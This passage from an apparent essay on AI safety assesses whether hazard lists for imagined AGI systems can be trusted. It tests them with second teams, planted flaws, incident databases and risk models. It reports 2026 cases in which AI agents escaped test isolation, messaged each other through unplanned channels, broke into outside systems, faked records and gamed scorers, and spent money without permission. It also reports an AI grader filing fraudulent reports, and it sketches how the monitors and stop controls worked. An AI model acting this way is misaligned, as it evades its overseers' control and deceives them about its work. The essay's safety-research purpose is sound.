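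These results are only partly relevant to finding hazards, because the question already included the failure and the general hazard. Nobody tested whether the models would have thought of unwanted drive force on their own. The experts also had long experience with cars. Two engineers who checked each case agreed on about 90% of the details before discussing them, but they were reviewing finished analyses, which is easier than writing separate ones.

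Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They tested their software on real STPA models built by engineers and researchers, and reported that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy. This is encouraging for routine parts of an analysis, but an STPA model of a real system gives a language model much more concrete information than a description of an imagined AGI would.

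Generated hazards can also be compared with past incidents. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) scores model-generated accident scenarios by their similarity to events in a voluntary aviation reporting system. The paper acknowledges that this gives too little credit to plausible events that haven't happened yet. The reports also contain few catastrophes, because people mostly report events they noticed and survived. There are no incident reports for an AGI, and its most important hazards may be unlike anything in other systems' reports, so this scoring would penalise the entries an analyst most wants to find.

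Another problem, raised by Gangopadhyay and colleagues, is that a model tested on public examples may have seen the answers during training. MILTON's description and many of its hazards appear in a published article, so a model that lists those hazards may be repeating them from memory. A fair test would need a new description and an unpublished expert analysis.

### Repeatable output and shared training

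Repeatability is easier to achieve with a model than with a person, and it is weaker evidence of a good analysis. A program that printed the same ten hazards for every system would be perfectly repeatable but almost useless. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same number of unsafe control actions on every run when it analysed Tetteh and colleagues' software, which shows only that its output hardly depends on the random seed.

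If a person repeats an analysis a month later and the two agree, that is at least some evidence of a settled way of working. A model's runs can agree because of its settings, whatever the quality of the list. Rerunning a model can find entries that appear only occasionally, but ten identical runs should count as one analyst.

Models from different companies are not fully independent either, because their developers train them on much of the same public text, including the arguments about AGI seeking resources, deceiving its operators and resisting shutdown. If five models all list these hazards for MILTON, the agreement may come from the same few authors. Giving all five the same description and prompt makes their lists even more alike.

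One of Tetteh and colleagues' tests suggests how much the models' omissions can overlap. Four models from three companies analysed the hazard analysis software, and a keyword search checked their work for 21 principles of good practice, such as not inventing safety standards. The models covered nine, 12, 15 and 17 of the principles. If their omissions had been independent, the four together would have missed about 0.3 principles on average. Together they missed four, the same number as the best model alone.

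Some of those four principles may have been hard for a keyword search to detect, and the models' instructions included all 21, so the test doesn't measure how well models discover new hazards. It does show why multiplying the miss rates of several models can greatly underestimate what they would miss together.

This suggests a cautious way to include models in a pool. People should write their own lists first, so that a model's fluent list doesn't shape what they think of. The organisers can then add the models' entries, counting all the models together as one supporter when deciding what to keep. If five models but no people listed an entry, it would have one supporter, and somebody would have to check the reasoning behind it.

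Language models can also help after the lists are complete. Gangopadhyay and colleagues found several studies that used models to look for doubts about a safety claim or arguments against it. For a list of AGI hazards, an analyst could ask a model what would have to be true of the system for each hazard to occur. The analyst can then compare the answer with the system's description, which is much easier than judging whether the hazard is real.

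## Testing a hazard list before the system exists

Analysts can't compare a hazard list for an imagined AGI with the real system, but they can test the people, method and system description behind the list. They can also write the list so that somebody can score it later.

| Test | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Second team, same description | Give the team the written description but not the first team's diagrams or hazards, then match the two lists | Both teams inherit any mistakes in the description |
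| Second team, own description | Give the team only a short brief, such as "an AGI runs a state's roads" | The lists may differ because the teams imagined different systems |
| One changed assumption | Alter one part of the description, repeat the analysis, and count the hazards that appear or vanish | Some hazards would have appeared or vanished anyway |
| Planted hazards | Write a test description with deliberate flaws and count how many the analysts find | The organisers can plant only flaws they have thought of |
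| Past technology | Give the analysts documents from before the technology came into use, then compare their list with what happened | The analysts may already know what happened |
| Dated list | Store the list unchanged, wait, and compare it with later events | The result may come too late to be useful |

### Second teams and changed assumptions

Running both tests with a second team shows how much of the disagreement comes from the description, as the second round of the ammonia project did. Suppose team A has described an AGI that runs a hospital pharmacy and has listed 100 hazards. Team B writes its own description from a one-line brief and lists 100 hazards for it. Team B then receives team A's description and lists 100 hazards for that one. If 20 hazards on team B's first list match team A's list, but 60 on its second list do, much of the disagreement came from the descriptions. Team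 B has to write its own description before it reads team A's, because reading team A's first would influence what it writes.

The test with a changed assumption needs a control, because people who repeat an analysis get different results even when the description stays the same, as the practitioners who analysed the Uber collision did. Suppose an analyst lists 100 hazards for an ordering AI that a pharmacist supervises, then repeats the analysis for one that nobody supervises, and 45 of the original hazards are missing from the second list. If 40 are also missing when the analyst repeats the analysis for the supervised AI, removing supervision explains only about five of the 45.

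Analysts can avoid most of this random variation by starting from the original list, crossing out every hazard that the new assumption rules out and then looking for new ones. This is also quicker. But they know which assumption has changed, so they may exaggerate its effects.

### Planted hazards and past technologies

Planting hazards gives the organisers a set of right answers, which no analysis of an AGI has. They might describe an ordering system in which the AI's instructions and the pharmacist's stop command pass through the same server, so that one fault could disable the stop command when it is most needed. If they plant 20 such flaws and the analysts find 15, the hit rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%. The false alarm rate is harder to work out, because an unexpected entry may be a real flaw that the organisers introduced by accident.

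Flaws that people invent for a test may be too easy to find. The organisers could include disguised flaws from real systems, such as the engine software flaw that shut down both of an aircraft's engines. Even then, finding a flaw in a finished description is easier than predicting what an unknown system would do.

Analysing a past technology comes closer to testing prediction. With electronic medical records, for example, the analysts would read plans from before a hospital adopted the records, and the organisers would check whether the analysts' list included the problems that Miller and Feigh describe. However, most analysts have seen a doctor type during an appointment, so they may already know some of these problems. An obscure technology is better, such as warehouse software that one company used for a few years. Language models make poor analysts for this test because they may have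 read about the outcome during training.

The organisers know how each technology turned out, which can bias their choices too. If they choose only technologies that failed badly, analysts who always predict disaster will score well. They should include some uneventful technologies and ask someone who doesn't know the outcomes to select the documents.

### Writing a hazard that somebody can score

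Many published risks are too vague to score. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected the risks that developers mention when they share models on the platform Hugging Face. Some were as vague as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", which any model will do. One developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which could lead to many different harms. Rao and colleagues recommend that a risk specify at least the situation and context in which the harm might occur.

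A prediction also needs a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true. One of the six categories in the 2021 review by McLean and colleagues is an AGI removing itself from the control of its human owners or managers. The table shows one way to turn this category into a prediction that can be scored.

| Part | Scorable version |
|---|---|
| Actor | An AI agent that a company or government is running |
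| Condition | Its operators order it to stop |
| Consequence | A copy keeps running for at least 24 hours on computers that the operators don't control |
| Date | Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029 |
| What counts as a match | The operators, or an investigator with access to their records, publicly confirm the event by the end of 2030. A copy that runs for less than 24 hours is a partial match. A copy that a person made is not a match |

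The extra year for confirmation matters because companies can be slow to notice what their agents have done. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that all four incidents happened in June, but that OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September.

Analysts can take some thresholds from existing work. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluation organisation METR, grades 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Its four tiers are based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest covers agents that stayed within their task, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active attempt to investigate them or shut them down. An analyst could write "reaches the highest tier" as the consequence of a hazard.

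Scorers also need evidence about the condition. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools so that investigators can examine them. Without logs, scorers may be unable to tell whether an agent received the order to stop. They should then record the result as unknown, not as a miss.

The scorable version covers much less than the original. For example, it leaves out an AGI that gradually takes over decisions while nobody tries to stop it. An analyst would need several scorable hazards to cover one broad category, and should keep the broad category for planning safeguards.

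A hazard is something that could happen, so an analyst who lists one isn't wrong just because it hasn't happened by 2029. Adding probabilities makes the list easier to score. If analysts give each of 50 hazards a 20% chance of occurring by then, about ten should occur. If none or 40 do, their judgement was probably poor.

### Comparing AI risks with incident databases

Rao and colleagues made the closest published comparison between lists of AI risks and real incidents. They used 37,401 mentions of risks by developers, 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI. A language model sorted the developers' mentions and the incidents into the repository's seven categories. The table shows five of these categories.

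| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use and misinformation. They defend the researchers' interest in social and economic harm as forward-looking, because such harm develops slowly and seldom makes the news. They may be right, but anyone could make the same argument for any category with few incidents.

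The comparison measures how much attention each category received, not how well the list predicted incidents. A list doesn't need to devote 22% of its entries to malicious use, because one specific entry could predict many incidents. The comparison also ignores dates, so a risk that researchers described after an incident counts as much as one they foresaw. Researchers probably described many risks after the fact, since *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) observes that research on AI harms tends to lag behind AI deployment.

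Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, came closer to checking whether existing lists were complete. They sorted 499 incidents involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video by type of harm, starting with the harms in two earlier classifications. They found only one kind of harm missing from the literature they had reviewed, which was AI-generated material overwhelming places meant for human work. For example, magazines stopped accepting online submissions after receiving too many poor ones written by AI.

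Finding only one new harm in 499 incidents is an impressive result for the earlier lists, but the test was not entirely fair. One classification had been developed partly by trying it out on reported incidents, so its creators had already seen some of the harms it needed to cover. Li and colleagues also imagined the worst case when a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed.

The mix of incidents also changes. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data from MIT's AI Incident Tracker, in which malicious actors account for 38% of incidents (567 of 1,498) and discrimination and toxicity for 16%. In Rao and colleagues' data, the shares were 22% and 27%. Some of the difference may come from how people or software sorted the incidents, but the same hazard list could get a different score in another year or with another database.

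These databases also contained little about the hazards that dominate writing on AGI. In Rao and colleagues' data, which ended in January 2025, AI pursuing its own goals accounted for less than 1% of recorded harms. Events in 2026 allow a better test of the lists' entries on these hazards.

### Earlier AGI lists and the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around these limits, communicated with one another, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face.

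Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

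OpenAI has also published reports on other incidents. According to Forlini, it had disclosed 19 by mid-October. In one, an agent questioned whether it had permission to use a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, and then used it.

The table below compares seven features of these incidents with the 2021 review and the MILTON list in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*. The matching is the author's own illustration, made with hindsight, and is not a published result.

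| What happened in 2026 | Closest earlier entry | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got out of an isolated test environment | "Containment fails", from two articles in the 2021 review | Named in advance |
| Agents faked small parts of the records of their actions | MILTON hides data that makes its performance look bad | Partly named |
| Agents cheated to get better scores | An AGI develops unsafe goals | Broad category only |
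| Agents broke into another company's systems | An AGI leaves human control | Broad category only |
| An agent spent money without permission | An AGI has poor ethics, morals or values | Broad category only |
| Agents communicated through a channel that nobody had planned | None | Not named |
| Agents took on one another's goals | None | Not named |

The earlier lists predicted one of the seven features if only specific entries count, and five if partial matches and broad categories count too. Adding the 2024 analysis of the combat aircraft wouldn't change either figure, because its closest category, goal alignment, is also broad.

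Faking records is only a partial match because the imagined MILTON hid bad results from the people in charge of it. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents faked records to fool the automatic scorer. The faked records were small and obvious tests.

Other people had predicted some of these features more precisely. OpenAI points out that researchers had seen AI systems cheat for rewards a decade earlier, when an agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. If AI researchers had written a list in 2021, it would probably have included such cheating. The poor score of these particular lists therefore doesn't show that the incidents were unforeseeable.

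### Hazards from connections that nobody drew

EAST-BL, the broken-links method behind the MILTON list, could not have identified the unplanned channel, because it covers only the effects of existing links failing. The escape and the break-in also created new connections. When agents took on one another's goals, the messages got through, and the problem was what the recipients did with them.

Analysts could also ask what would happen if two unconnected actors became connected. For MILTON, that would add 510 questions, one for each possible one-way link that the team didn't draw. That is a lot of work, but they could start with the links that would give an AI access to something new.

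The diagram would also need to show at least two copies of the AI. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same research model. A diagram that shows all the copies as one actor won't prompt anyone to ask whether they could communicate with each other.

This gap is the most useful result of the comparison because it doesn't depend on how generously anyone matches the entries. The missing hazard wasn't limited to one system. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also used an outside wiki as a message board to share tips on cheating in evaluations. An updated AGI hazard list should include unplanned communication between agents.

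### Limits of the comparison

The score of five out of seven depends on choices made in hindsight. Combining the last two features into "agents cooperated without permission" would change it to five out of six, or 83%, without any change to the lists or the incidents. Similarly, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) asks whether incident databases should count repeated occurrences of the same failure as one incident or many. The message boards could count as one missed hazard or several.

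Even well-informed people can disagree about whether such events were predictable. One of the investigators wrote a post called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The commentator Zvi discussed an earlier set of failures at OpenAI in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* and said that none was exactly unexpected. Both reactions may be reasonable, since a person can expect agents to misbehave and still be surprised by what 1,200 of them do together.

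The test needs a control because broad categories may fit invented incidents as easily as real ones. The organisers could mix ten real incidents with ten equally plausible invented ones, and ask people who don't know which are real to match them all to the list. Ideally, these people would have missed the news about the real incidents. If eight real incidents and eight invented ones fit "an AGI leaves human control" or another category, there is no evidence that the list can be used to distinguish what happened from what didn't. If eight real incidents and only two invented ones fit, the evidence is much stronger.

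The comparison also can't show how many of the earlier entries were false alarms. Most of MILTON's 363 hazards have had no chance to occur, because no AGI manages a state's roads. Other hazards may be developing too slowly to appear in any list of incidents. Li and colleagues note that the databases they used define an incident as a single event, so the databases would probably miss gradual harms such as people's loss of skills.

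The systems also differ, since MILTON is a public service with a permanent staff and the agents in July were research models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. Some hazards will carry over, but neither a match nor a missing entry proves whether the MILTON team was right about an AGI on the roads.

Finally, the public record is incomplete. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says that OpenAI chose not to disclose the wiki incident because it was similar to ones it had already shared. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The July investigation was also limited, because Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. Those agents made errors, and they were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

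### How descriptions age

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* places MILTON in about 2050, based on estimates that AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2070. Those estimates came from papers published in 2011 and 2016, at least seven years before the MILTON study appeared in 2023. Leaders of several large AI companies now expect AGI within a few years. If they are right, 2050 is about 20 years too late.

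Some of the description already looks dated. In the MILTON study, only people monitor the system, but OpenAI now also uses AI models to monitor and grade other AI models. Forlini reports that in October 2026 one of these graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. The MILTON list could not have included a dishonest AI monitor. The description also has a single AGI, whereas the July evaluation involved tens of thousands of agents.

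The risks people worry about can change quickly too. Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers had reported by 2022 with those reported by 2024. The share about malicious use had grown fourfold, to 4%, and the share about privacy and security sixfold, to 3%, while the share about misinformation had fallen to about a third of its earlier level. The two categories that grew were still small, but someone reading a list written in 2022 would have had little reason to expect the change.

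A team can write beside each assumption what would make it out of date. For example, the assumption "Only people monitor MILTON" would expire when a road authority first used one AI system to monitor another. The team would then reconsider the hazards that depend on that assumption and look for new ones, without repeating the whole analysis. The team could also analyse the system for two dates, such as 2030 and 2050, and mark the hazards that appear on both lists.

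Hazards that depend least on the AGI will probably stay valid longest. Car manufacturers will need crash data in 2030 and in 2050, so the hazard of not receiving it should still apply after most changes to the description. The entries about MILTON leaving human control are much more likely to need rewriting, because they depend on what the system can do and who is watching it.

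## Which decisions about AGI such a list can support

A list of AGI hazards can be good enough for one decision and far too unreliable for another. An engineer can use one good entry to fix a flaw, even if the other entries are poor and the list is neither complete nor repeatable. A regulator who approves a system because the list contains nothing alarming is relying on the analysts to have left out nothing important, which is a much stronger requirement.

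### Prompting designers and planning tests

Using the list to prompt designers requires the least reliability, because somebody checks each entry before acting on it. Suppose the designers of the hospital's ordering AI receive a list of 100 hazards and spend ten minutes on each. That takes about 17 hours, and five useful entries could easily justify that time even if the other 95 are wrong or already familiar. The evidence supports this use best for ordinary software and procedures, such as the engine software that Rolls-Royce changed after an STPA analysis. For the AGI itself, an entry can only suggest a question. A good further test would be to have the designers write their own list first, then record which of the analysts' entries they had missed and which changed the design.

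Planning tests requires somewhat more from the list, because a hazard missing from it may go untested. A company that had planned its tests from the MILTON list alone would have had no reason to check whether its agents could communicate through an unplanned channel, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the agents wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages, used it as a message board, and reached the internet through it.

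Testers can use a hazard list to choose some of their tests, but they should keep part of the budget for open-ended attempts to make the system misbehave. If those attempts keep turning up serious problems that no entry covers, the list is too narrow. A passed test is a poor reason to delete an entry. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that failing to make a system show a capability doesn't prove that the system lacks it.

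### Comparing designs and ranking hazards

Suppose the hospital is choosing between a design in which the pharmacist approves every order and one in which the AI places small orders on its own. Analysts list 40 hazards for the first and 55 for the second. The difference may mean nothing, because people get different results when they repeat an analysis, and dividing the information more finely can lengthen a list even when the system hasn't changed.

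Comparing the entries in the two designs' hazard lists works better than comparing the totals. The same analysts should work through both designs at the same level of detail and look for hazards that only one design has. If they forget that the wholesaler could go bankrupt, they forget it for both designs, and the comparison may still be sound. But missing a hazard that only one design has, such as many small orders adding up to a very large one, does affect the comparison.

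The evidence therefore supports using the lists to point out specific differences between two designs of an imagined AGI, but not choosing a design because its list is shorter. Several teams could then make the comparison separately. If seven out of eight prefer the same design, that is fairly good evidence for that design, since eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly only about 7% of the time. The evidence is weaker if all eight teams hold the same beliefs about AGI.

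Ranking hazards is harder to justify, because severity and likelihood ratings have been unreliable even for familiar workplace risks. A company can use ratings of AGI hazards to decide what to look at first, but it shouldn't drop hazards that score low, as HFMEA teams do. Before relying on a ranking, it should have several people rate the whole list separately and compare their top tens. If two people chose their top tens at random from 100 hazards, they would share one on average, so sharing two or three is weak agreement.

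### Claiming that no major hazard was missed

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. Anyone who argues this from a hazard list must claim that the list includes every hazard that could make the risk unacceptable.

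The evidence doesn't support that claim for an AGI. At the warfarin clinic, two workshops largely missed the most serious risks of an existing service that the participants knew well.

Planting flaws in a system description could test the claim, but the test would need many flaws. If analysts find all 20 planted flaws, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1%, they would have to find about 300 without missing any. Even that would cover only the kinds of flaw that the people planting them could think of.

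A developer can make a narrower claim, such as "we have a safeguard for every hazard that three separate teams found in this description". Readers then need to check the description. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that people writing a safety case may exclude some risks by choosing a convenient context that is narrower than the one the AI will work in. A safety case for one hospital pharmacy could be sound and still not cover what happens when the AIs at 40 hospitals all react to the same rumour of a shortage.

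Another approach is to argue that the AI lacks an ability that many hazards require. An AI that can't reach the internet can't open an account with a second wholesaler, whether or not anybody listed that hazard. This argument depends less on having a complete list, but the inability needs testing too. OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet in July, but they found a way to reach it.

Some safeguards also work against hazards that nobody listed. According to 日本時事新聞, on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a flaw in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Such monitoring doesn't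 require anyone to predict the agent's route, but someone still has to recognise the behaviour as a problem.

### How an omitted hazard affects a probability

A hazard list needs to be most reliable when it is used to estimate probabilities, because it has to be nearly complete and the probability assigned to each entry has to be about right. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts break each route to an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step, multiply these to get the probability of the route, and add up the results for all the routes. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear industry uses it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core.

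Suppose the hospital wants to know the chance that its ordering AI will leave a patient without a vital medicine in a given year. The analysts have listed three pathways to that outcome.

| Pathway | Chance of the first event | Chance of the second event, given the first | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI fails to order a medicine that is running out, and the pharmacist doesn't notice | 2% | 10% | 0.20% |
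| The AI orders the wrong strength, and the pharmacist approves it | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| The AI stays suspended over a long weekend, and stocks run out | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| **Total** | | | **0.35%** |

Suppose that nobody thought of the other hospitals. There is a 5% chance each year that a rumour makes all their AIs order extra at once, and a 20% chance that this leaves the hospital without a medicine that a patient needs. That pathway adds 1 percentage point, so the real total is about 1.35%, nearly four times the estimate.

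Giving a range wouldn't solve the problem. If the analysts allow for each listed probability being wrong by a factor of two in either direction, they will report a range from about 0.18% to 0.70%, which excludes the real figure of 1.35%. Better data on the three listed pathways would narrow the range without moving it closer to the real figure.

The omission also distorts decisions about safeguards. Suppose a new stock alarm halves the risk on all three listed pathways. The estimate falls by half, but the real risk falls by only about 13%, from 1.35% to 1.17%. The hospital might do better to keep a reserve of vital medicines. If the reserve covers nine out of ten shortages, whatever their cause, the real risk falls to about 0.13%.

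Analysts could add a margin for missing pathways if they had records from similar systems. If three in every ten past shortages had followed a pathway that wasn't on the list, they could divide 0.35% by 0.7 and report 0.5%. No such records exist for AGI. The closest available test is to score dated predictions about existing AI agents and count how many real incidents followed a pathway that nobody had listed. Until analysts do well on that test, a precise probability of an AGI catastrophe based on a hazard list deserves very little trust. It could be too low because the list omits pathways, or too high because some listed pathways are impossible.

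### Adapting the method to AI

Wisakanto and colleagues have turned probabilistic risk assessment into a spreadsheet workbook for assessing AI systems. It starts from a taxonomy with four categories: the AI's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (such as tools and access) and the parts of society or nature it could harm. Assessors take one aspect of the system at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while holding everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible.

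They also ask what harm the AI could do by succeeding, as well as by failing. This would help find hazards like MILTON's possible campaign against human drivers, which involves no failure. Assessors can then look at pairs of aspects, trace pathways forwards from the AI and backwards from the harm, and add entries from incident databases.

Severity has six levels and likelihood has nine, with the likelihood levels falling by powers of ten. The wide bands are meant to avoid false precision. Team members make their estimates independently, compare their reasoning where they differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. This protects against underrating listed hazards but doesn't address any that the list omits.

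The headline result is the highest risk level that any pathway received, whereas the hospital example used a sum. The result therefore doesn't change if the list leaves out a minor pathway, but it can be much too low if the list leaves out the worst one.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They warn that assessors may fixate on the specific hazards in the taxonomy, which are only examples. Assessors decide for themselves when they have examined an aspect thoroughly enough, and record why. The results "may not be perfectly reproducible", and the method can't completely deal with risks that nobody is aware of or understands, so they advise leaving an ample buffer for these. The workbook was still in early user testing when they described it, and they hoped later studies would examine how consistently people use it and how many hazards they cover. For now, there is good reason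 to expect assessors to miss fewer hazards with the taxonomy than if they started without a list, but it can't show how many they still miss.

### What rules and company frameworks require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers four types of systemic risk, according to Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*:

- cyber offence
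- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

The code also describes risk modelling, a structured process for specifying the pathways through which such a risk could materialise. The fixed categories make a company less likely to overlook a whole type of risk. But two companies could both list "loss of control" and describe entirely different pathways, and engineers need the pathways to know what to fix.

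Company frameworks concentrate on dangerous capabilities, tests and safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that set out when to evaluate models and when to halt development or deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 requires safeguards for models that reach certain capability thresholds, and an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to use. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of policies from 2025, quotes Anthropic's commitment to write a case that "identifies the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals". This aim is more modest than finding every risk, and probably more realistic.

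A framework's scope can leave out hazards, just as a diagram can. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and EU law. It covers models that OpenAI has released and some internal use where a model might get around oversight. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face two months later were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

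OpenAI has since moved towards safety cases. In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. These reviews are good times to recheck a hazard list, because a list that was adequate for an isolated model may not be adequate once staff give the model access to company messages and source code.

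Outsiders are also getting more involved. Four organisations evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad evaluations and varied work with external testers.

None of these provisions requires a second team to list the hazards independently. External testers may well find hazards that the company missed, but if they start from the company's list of concerns, they repeat the testing and not the search for hazards. A rule could fix this with little extra work by requiring companies to give outsiders the system description before the hazard list, and to publish how far the outsiders' list overlaps with their own. Such a rule would fit naturally in the California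 bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, which OpenAI has announced it supports.

### Whether reliability is the right standard

Some researchers think reliability is the wrong thing to demand of hazard analysis. Teams that find different hazards can produce a longer list together, and the discussion may do more good than the list. Potts and colleagues found little overlap between the two warfarin workshops, but they still call discussion of risks by a healthcare team "powerful". They suggest that making staff more aware of risks may improve safety as much as identifying the hazards does.

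Their survey gives this some support. Four of the five people in the HFMEA workshop said it had changed their understanding of the risks in their work, but only one of the five in the shorter SWIFT workshop did. The study didn't measure whether the clinic became safer. The participants also worked on the service they were discussing, so the next day they could use what they had learned. The people who discussed MILTON were researchers, and the staff of a future road authority, who weren't part of that discussion, will have only the list.

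Potts and colleagues warn that the structure of hazard analysis methods may lead practitioners to treat the results as highly reliable and valid. A table of 363 entries looks more authoritative than the same guesses written as prose. The danger seems greater for AGI because readers have so little experience to check the list against.

Defenders of systematic hazard analysis can reply that a list of worries written without a technique may be worse. In the vending machine study, students who used a technique did better than those who didn't, though some of their advantage may have come from their extra training and finished diagrams.

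The warfarin clinic provides evidence for the opposite conclusion, because interviews and ordinary board meetings had raised hazards that both workshops missed. That comparison wasn't fair either, because the board met several times a year and included doctors, commissioners and patient representatives, while each workshop had five people and lasted a few hours.

A fairer experiment would give randomly chosen analysts the same description of an AGI and the same amount of time, but have half use STPA and half start from a blank page. The organisers would plant flaws in the description and count each group's hits and false alarms. They should also ask the analysts and some outside readers how confident they were in each list. If the STPA lists were only slightly better but readers trusted them far more, both sides would be partly right, because STPA would have improved the analysis but raised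 confidence by more than the improvement justified.

The choice of standard depends on who will use the result. People who took part in the discussion know which entries were confident and which were guesses, so they can benefit from an analysis even if nobody could repeat it. A reader who gets only the list can't tell which entries were guesses, and needs evidence that the list is reliable before using it.

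### The record a reviewer should ask for

The table shows what a reviewer should ask for, with examples for the hospital's ordering AI.

| Item | Example of a useful answer | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Description and assumptions | The full text the analysts used, with numbered assumptions such as "7. Only one hospital uses this AI" | A hazard exists only because of something the analysts made up |
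| Analysts | Each person's expertise and links to the developer, plus any language models they used | Everyone had the same background and beliefs about AGI |
| Matching rules | "A full match needs the same event and the same consequence. Two people matched the lists separately and agreed on 85% of pairs" | Generous matching made the lists look more alike |
| Overlap with a second team | "We listed 80 hazards and they listed 70. There were 30 full and 10 partial matches, so the overlap is 25% to 36%" | Another team would have produced a very different list |
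| Exclusions | "We left out cyberattacks. The 12 entries we removed are attached, with reasons" | Somebody raised a serious hazard and the team set it aside |
| Date | "Finished on March 3, 2027. Repeat if the AI gets internet access" | The description no longer fits the system |

Much of this takes little extra work, because assessors who use Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook already record the date, the team's make-up, the system's version, their access to the system and their assumptions. Measuring the overlap with a second team's list takes the most effort, and developers will probably be tempted to leave it out.

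A reviewer who receives a list without that figure can roughly estimate it in a day by asking two outsiders to read the description, without seeing the list, and write down the ten hazards that worry them most. If the list omits several serious hazards they named, the developer shouldn't use it to claim that it covers every major hazard, though the designers may still find it worth reading.
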